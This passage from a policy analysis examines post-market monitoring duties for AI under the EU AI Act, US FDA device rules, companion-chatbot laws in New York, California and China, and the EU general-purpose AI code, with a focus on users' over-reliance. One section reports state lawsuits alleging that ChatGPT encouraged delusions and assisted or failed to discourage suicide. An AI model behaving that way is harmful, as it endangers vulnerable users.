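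Article 72 also requires data that let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Chapter III, Section 2, the requirements for high-risk systems. Among these requirements, Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much.

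On the narrow reading, these are requirements for the design. A screen that explained the score and warned about automation bias at release still does so three years later, so the system still complies even if nobody reads the warning. Article 72 does not mention reliance, and it requires only monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. Recital 155, in the Act's preamble, says monitoring is key to dealing with systems that continue to "learn" after release, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking at least partly of software that changes.

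More of the Act's text supports the broad reading. Article 3 defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which providers "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems". Recital 155 likewise refers to experience of use. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. If an unchanged design always remained compliant, providers would have little reason to keep evaluating compliance with Articles 13 and 14.

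Article 72 also requires providers, where relevant, to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. For example, when the hospital's chat assistant reports a score of 30 as "low risk", the nurse doesn't see the score provider's explanation. That provider would have good reason to examine this under Article 72, even though its own software hasn't changed.

A modest version of the broad reading seems the most convincing. A provider can hardly judge whether its warning helps nurses resist automation bias without some evidence of whether they resist it. A yearly simulator test with planted errors at a few hospitals might be enough, without logging every nurse's decisions. A rise in over-reliance wouldn't prove that the design had stopped complying, since a good design can make careful use possible and exhausted nurses may still be careless. The courts will have to settle the question,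 but they haven't had a case yet because the duties haven't taken practical effect.

Spain's AI supervision agency has already published practical advice, which combines the two readings. In a non-binding guide to Article 72, AESIA (2025) includes human oversight and transparency among the requirements that providers should keep checking. But its suggested indicators of what users do are

- log-ins,
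- predictions requested per user,
- time spent in a session,
- interactions with the interface,
- statistics on what each user enters, and
- the number of different places a user logs in from.

None of these would show whether a user accepted, edited or overrode an output. However, AESIA presents the list as a minimum and tells providers to choose indicators based on their own risk assessment. A provider that had identified over-reliance as a risk should therefore add a measure of it, but one that had overlooked the risk could track every indicator on the list without noticing the omission.

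Other parts of the guide are more useful for monitoring how systems are used. One example is software that recommends employees for promotion. The employer can't easily tell whether someone the software didn't recommend should have been promoted, so AESIA suggests having the personnel department assess a control sample of employees as it did before. The provider can then compare those decisions with what the software would have recommended. The sample also provides retraining data that the software's recommendations haven't influenced. However, the comparison measures agreement with the old process, which may also have been unfair.

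AESIA also advises telling managers that "96% precision" means 96 of every 100 people the software recommended were correct recommendations. It adds that the figure doesn't count mistakes about people the software didn't recommend. A manager who overlooks this makes much the same error as a nurse who assumes that patients without a "high risk" label are safe.

### When a change in use counts as a change in the system

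The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose.

The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Staff can't change it just by using the system differently. The table applies these definitions to some changes that could happen at the hospital. The results are only probable, since no court has ruled on such cases.

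| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The provider installs new weights that it hadn't planned for, and they affect compliance | The system needs a new assessment |
| The hospital's IT department adds a "no action needed" box that is already ticked | The hospital may become the provider, unless the original assessment allowed for this setting |
| A bed manager uses the score to decide who can go home | No new assessment, but the hospital breaks its duty to follow the instructions |
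| The hospital adopts a general chatbot to rank emergency patients | The hospital may become the provider of a high-risk system |
| Agency nurses who check less take over the night shifts | No new assessment |
| Staff come to read "high risk" as "certain" | No new assessment |

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The same applies if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a chatbot to rank emergency patients.

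A written hospital policy to use the chatbot to decide which patients to see first would be strong evidence of a new purpose, while one nurse asking it would be much weaker evidence. The case is harder to judge when the habit spreads to the whole ward without anyone deciding on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes general-purpose systems in high-risk fields among its case studies. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

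When a hospital becomes the provider in this way, the chatbot's original provider must normally help it. Under the 2026 changes to Article 25, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Makers of general chatbots have an obvious reason to put this in their terms, and doing so would leave the hospital responsible for a system it can't examine.

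The last two changes in the table lead to no new assessment, however many patients they affect. This is reasonable, because a provider doesn't control whom a hospital hires, and reassessing unchanged software after every change of staff would be expensive. But without a new assessment, ordinary monitoring is the only part of the Act likely to detect these changes before they cause serious harm. If the narrow reading of Article 72 is right, the provider may not have to look for them.

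### Systems already on the market

Many systems will be exempt from even this monitoring. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the new rules apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can go on selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

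Suppose a provider sells the risk score to one hospital in July 2028, just before the rules for medical devices apply, and to 200 more over the next five years. The software's users grow from a few hundred nurses to tens of thousands, many in hospitals quite unlike the first. The provider would still have no duty under Article 72 to monitor this wider use, because the number and kind of users aren't part of the design.

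The exemption may also discourage improvements. If the provider learned that nurses were misreading the label, replacing it with a clearer display might count as a significant design change and bring the whole system under the Act. Leaving the label alone would add no duties under these rules. But the exemption also spares hospitals from losing software they depend on when its maker can't afford a new assessment, and medical device law continues to apply.

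Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A state-run hospital may benefit from this deadline if it counts as a public authority.

### What applies before December 2027

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Standards and national regulators weren't ready, so the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 9, 13, 14, 25 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and the other products covered by Annex I.

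Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment didn't postpone, and readers of the law disagree about what that means. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in many of the Annex I products. This reading has a basis in the text. The original Act delayed Article 6(1), which classifies these products as high-risk, together with all "corresponding obligations". The amendment replaced that clause with one that delays only the three sections of Chapter III. Read literally, the new clause brought monitoring and incident reporting for these products forward by a year.

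Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting as well in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Commission's presentation on the proposed amendment, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), supports this reading. The Commission pointed out that Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, so no system counts as high-risk until that article applies. Duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but they have no practical effect because nobody is subject to them. The final amendment also postponed the classification rules in Article 6, so the argument still holds.

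Two other parts of the Act make it almost certain that Articles 72 and 73 require nothing of providers in practice until December 2027. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with Section 2, which doesn't apply yet, so they would have nothing to check against. Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, which includes every system on sale today, unless their design changes significantly after that date.

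Providers still have reasons to start earlier. A system first sold after the deadline will need its monitoring plan from the first day. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, with a list of what they must contain, by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need a plan.

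The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. That is sensible, since a list written for insulin pumps would suit hiring software badly. But it leaves each provider to decide whether to record how often users override its system, which a binding list could have required. The Commission could still put overrides and audits of errors that users accepted in the template. Many providers would probably include them, if only because a regulator might ask why they had left them out.

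Hospitals have a different reason to start measuring reliance before the rules apply. A hospital that waits will have nothing to compare its first results with, and may mistake a habit that formed years earlier for the normal way of using the score.

One duty about users' understanding already applies. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures on AI literacy among their staff. These measures originally had to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of literacy. Since the amendment, organisations need only support its development and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The hospital must therefore take steps to help nurses understand the score, but Article 4 doesn't expressly require it to check whether they do.

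## Monitoring duties for medical devices, companion chatbots and general-purpose models

Providers can argue that the AI Act requires them to monitor only their software, not the people who use it. US medical device law requires companies to report injuries, including some that involve users' mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often clinicians accept wrong outputs. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide, but not dependence on the chatbot. Draft Chinese rules from December 2025 would require providers to assess how dependent their users are. The EU's code for general-purpose models calls for developers to keep monitoring after release, mainly for risks that could harm very large numbers of people.

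### Injury reports and change plans for medical devices

Suppose an American hospital buys the risk score, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A nurse accepts a score that is far too low, and the patient dies. If the software may have contributed, the hospital must report the death within 10 working days and the manufacturer within 30 days. The rules list user error among the ways a device can contribute, so a death could be reportable even if the score was right and the nurse misread it.

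These reports depend on someone suspecting the software, but a nurse who skipped a check because of a low score may remember only that the patient got worse quickly. The reports also have no denominator, so the FDA could not learn from ten of them how many wrong scores nurses saw or how many they caught.

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its entries for AI devices that the agency authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and what remained was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices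 may be safer, but their problems may also be reported less often, because people notice a broken pump more easily than a score they relied on too much.

American law also lets a manufacturer agree changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model each year, and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

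A plan like this could help a hospital work out why nurses' behaviour had changed, provided the manufacturer also announced the date of each update. But it covers only the manufacturer's changes to the device. It would not cover a change in staffing, such as when agency nurses who check less take over the night shifts.

Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one condition is the clinician's ability to independently review the basis for a recommendation. Clinicians do not have to carry out that review, so software could stay outside the rules even if the staff who use it gradually stop checking.

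In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance saying that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

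### Where the 9% figure comes from

The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues quote for surveillance plans comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which Muralidharan and colleagues published in *NPJ Digital Medicine* in October 2024. That review covered 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 9% of the approval documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release, a narrower category than surveillance plans.

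A manufacturer can have a plan without running such a study, and can monitor its product without saying so in a public document. The 9% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders seldom learn how a device will be monitored, but weaker evidence that nobody monitors it. It also predates the draft guidance, so it can't show whether manufacturers have improved since.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, though most of them did not check continuously for drift.

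For nearly all AI medical devices cleared by the FDA, a hospital that monitored patient outcomes would have no published result to compare with its own. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had evaluations of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

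### What the FDA asked about users

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists user behaviour and workflow among the things that can affect a system after release. Two of its 15 questions are about users: how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" influence a device's performance over time, and which design features, training or communication keep use safe as systems evolve.

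The first question treats users' behaviour as a possible cause of changes in performance. That is useful, but a hospital could answer it without measuring over-reliance. The document was also a request for information and created no duties.

The FDA received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that commenters disagreed. Device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, partly because small and rural hospitals may lack the staff. Patients wanted monitoring to be transparent and to measure harms that standard reports miss, such as extra appointments and confusion about why their care had changed.

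People can change how they use a locked model, one that doesn't update itself, after its release. The hospital's risk score was locked for three years while its users, their habits and their reading of "high risk" all changed. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring after release. A locked model does avoid the risk of learning something harmful from new data, but an exemption would remove monitoring from the cases in which people are the most likely cause of a change.

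The hospitals' position has a gap too, because manufacturers would still need the hospitals' records of what nurses did after seeing a score.

### What followed in 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Like the 2025 request, it is not binding, and it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

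The paper rates a system's risk before release partly by what would happen if someone relied on a wrong output. It also considers that patients may be less able than clinicians to judge an answer, and that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on. The monitoring methods that Arnold & Porter list from the paper are mostly about the product rather than its users: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples, and watching for declining performance. A clinician who reviews a sample of answers can find the wrong ones, but can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone acted on them.

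The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. This makes sense for a chatbot, since no test before release could cover every question people might ask it. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before and been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The exchange would also serve patients poorly if the FDA accepted uncertainty about how people use a device and then monitored only its answers. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the agency hasn't yet turned it into a proposal.

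On 3 December ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. According to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026), volunteer hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its own lab, and a public website will show the results.

According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questioned how much protection a nominal human review gives, using the example of a clinician who has to review an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. If the hospitals supply data on whether clinicians accepted or overrode each output, ECRI could compare over-reliance across hospitals. With only outputs and diagnoses, it could measure the devices' accuracy but not what clinicians did with the results. Twelve months is also rather short for studying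 habits that may take years to form, and hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their AI more carefully than most.

### Three sets of rules for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Their effects on users are the main reason to regulate them, but the only effects the American laws require companies to measure are those on suicide and self-harm.

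| | New York | California (SB 243) | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must detect | Users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same | Users' emotions, their dependence on the service, and threats to life |
| What it must do | Refer the user to crisis services; state at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | Refer the user to crisis services and prevent harmful replies about suicide; send known minors a reminder every three hours | Intervene in extreme distress or addiction; suggest a pause after two hours; have a person take over if a user threatens suicide |
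| What it must report | Nothing regularly | Yearly referral count and protocols, to the state Office of Suicide Prevention | Safety assessments, to provincial internet regulators |
| Legal status | In force since 5 November 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026; reports start on 1 July 2027 | Comments closed on 25 January 2026 |

New York's law on AI companions, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires companies to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal talk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Without regular reports, the attorney general may not learn that a company's detection is poor until something has gone wrong.

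*Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) became law on 13 October 2025. It requires companies to publish their protocols and the Office of Suicide Prevention to post data from the yearly reports online. It also allows people injured by a violation to sue.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft on 27 December 2025, and the final rules may differ. The draft would apply to AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence while protecting their privacy, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user threatened suicide. Companies whose services have at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would have to give the regulator a safety assessment covering, among other things, how long people use the service and how well the company recognises high-risk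 users. The draft is the only one of the three texts that would require companies to look for dependence in users who never mention self-harm.

### What California's number will measure

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required more informative data than the later one. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the earlier version, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. Independent auditors would have checked that they complied. According to the Legislature's separate analysis of the later version, companies report how many times they referred a user to crisis services and what protocols they have.

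Referrals are easy to count, but the total is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many users express suicidal thoughts and what share of them the software detects. Suppose 2,000 of a company's users express such thoughts in one year, and its software detects half of them and refers each one once. The company reports 1,000 referrals. The next year the number of such users falls to 1,800, but the software improves and detects 80% of them, so the company reports 1,440 referrals, an increase of 44%. A newspaper that compared the two totals would probably conclude that users were worse off, although fewer of them had expressed suicidal thoughts and the software had detected a larger share of those who did.

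A company could also lower its count by making its software less sensitive. The law's requirement to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" is meant to prevent this, but according to Mondaq, the law doesn't specify any. Psychologists have tested questionnaires for this purpose, but those need a person to answer them, and a chatbot company will probably use a classifier applied to ordinary conversation instead. Two companies could both have evidence for their classifiers and still get very different counts from the same chats.

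Counting how often the chatbot raised suicide would have had the advantage of measuring the product's own behavior. If that count rose while the number of users stayed the same, the company would have had to examine its own system first. Neither version would have measured dependence, because a user who gave up friends for a chatbot but never mentioned suicide would not appear in either count.

The reminders have a similar weakness. Three hours is a long session. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes six times a day would total four hours but might not trigger a reminder for a continuing session. None of the three texts requires companies to test whether their reminders help.

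### The case for a duty to look, and the objections

Supporters of SB 243 argued that some users had become intensely dependent on chatbots or withdrawn from real relationships, and that few meaningful safeguards existed, according to the California Legislature. The evidence on emotional dependence is mixed for average users but more worrying for a small minority. Companies also have a commercial reason not to monitor dependence closely, because attached users tend to keep paying. A legal duty applies to all companies, including careless ones, and a common reporting format would at least let outsiders compare them.

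Privacy is the most serious objection. Users lose privacy when software examines every message for signs of despair, and they lose more when people read some of the chats to check the software's accuracy. The reports published later are a small part of the problem, since California's contain no personal information about users, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes. Protecting minors may require still more data. Epstein Becker Green observes that the California law doesn't explain how a company should find out who is a minor. A company that wants to be sure may ask everyone for identification.

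China's draft would intrude most on privacy because it would require the most measurement. A running estimate of each user's emotions and dependence would be valuable to an advertiser, a blackmailer or a government. The prospect of a call to their parents might also lead users to hide suicidal thoughts, as might OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts. But a call to a relative could save a life where a telephone number on a screen may not.

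A narrower duty could avoid much of this. A company could survey a random sample of consenting adult users twice a year about loneliness, time with friends and attempts to cut down, and publish the results with the response rate. The survey would measure dependence more directly than a count of referrals, without scoring every user. It couldn't identify which users are in danger, so companies would still need crisis detection.

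### Pressure from lawsuits

Companies may also measure harm because they fear being sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The courts haven't decided whether the allegations are true.

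Suits like these cover harms that SB 243's reports leave out, including delusions, but they could either encourage or discourage monitoring. A company that measures dependence can find a problem early and show a court that it acted, but it also creates documents proving that it knew. Its lawyers might reasonably prefer that it not measure dependence at all. A duty to measure removes that choice, which is a good argument for having one even where victims can already sue.

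### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The companies that train general-purpose models are often further from the user than device manufacturers or chatbot companies are. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

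Signatories agree to collect information after release about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and to update their risk assessment if it no longer holds. The code suggests methods that include

- gathering feedback from users,
- offering forms and anonymous channels for reporting incidents,
- talking regularly to people the model affects, and
- watching public forums and social media for patterns of use.

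Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a model is involved in a death, for example, the company must submit its first report within 10 days of learning of the involvement.

The code therefore covers effects and patterns of use, so it is broader than a duty to repeat accuracy tests. But the purpose of the monitoring is to assess systemic risks. The code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. Signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to public health. A company could decide that these include emotional dependence among millions of users, but hardly that they include nurses on one ward who have stopped checking a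 model's output.

### When others run the application

A signatory that runs its own chatbot can study how people use it, and is expected under the code to monitor its model in that chatbot. The hospital's chat assistant is harder to monitor because a software firm built it on another company's model. That company may have no record of the nurse's question, and it can't see that the check was cancelled.

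*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by a group of mostly Google researchers, proposes dividing the monitoring of healthcare AI between developers and adopters. Product developers would track drift and stability, while the organisations that adopt a product would monitor the safety of clinical workflows or how consumers use it. The researchers acknowledge that data held in separate organisations may limit this monitoring. They also think people's prompts and expectations will keep changing with experience, so pre-release tests will gradually stop resembling real use.

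This division of duties is sensible because a model developer should not be reading patients' records. But if nobody connects the parties' results, a rise in wrong answers that users accept could go unnoticed even when each party does its share.

Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because a general-purpose system's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the other systems around it. A developer that doesn't know those details can't work out each application's risks in advance, so it relies even more on information from the firms that do.

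A developer can probably comply with the code without that information. The code calls for monitoring appropriate to systemic risk and leaves the methods fairly open, so user feedback, incident reports and studies of the developer's own chatbot may be enough. But the developer's own users are an imperfect substitute for other organizations' users. For example, a person who asks a free chatbot about a headache has different training, time and responsibilities from a nurse with a ward full of patients.

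The developer could learn more by using its contracts to ask the firms that build on its model for a few figures each year: the number of users by occupation, the share of answers users edited or rejected, the results of any tests of whether users catch planted errors, and the number of reported incidents. Small firms would find these figures expensive to collect, so the developer could limit the request to large firms and dangerous uses. It would still receive only what its customers had measured, so a hospital that had never tested its nurses would have no test results to send.
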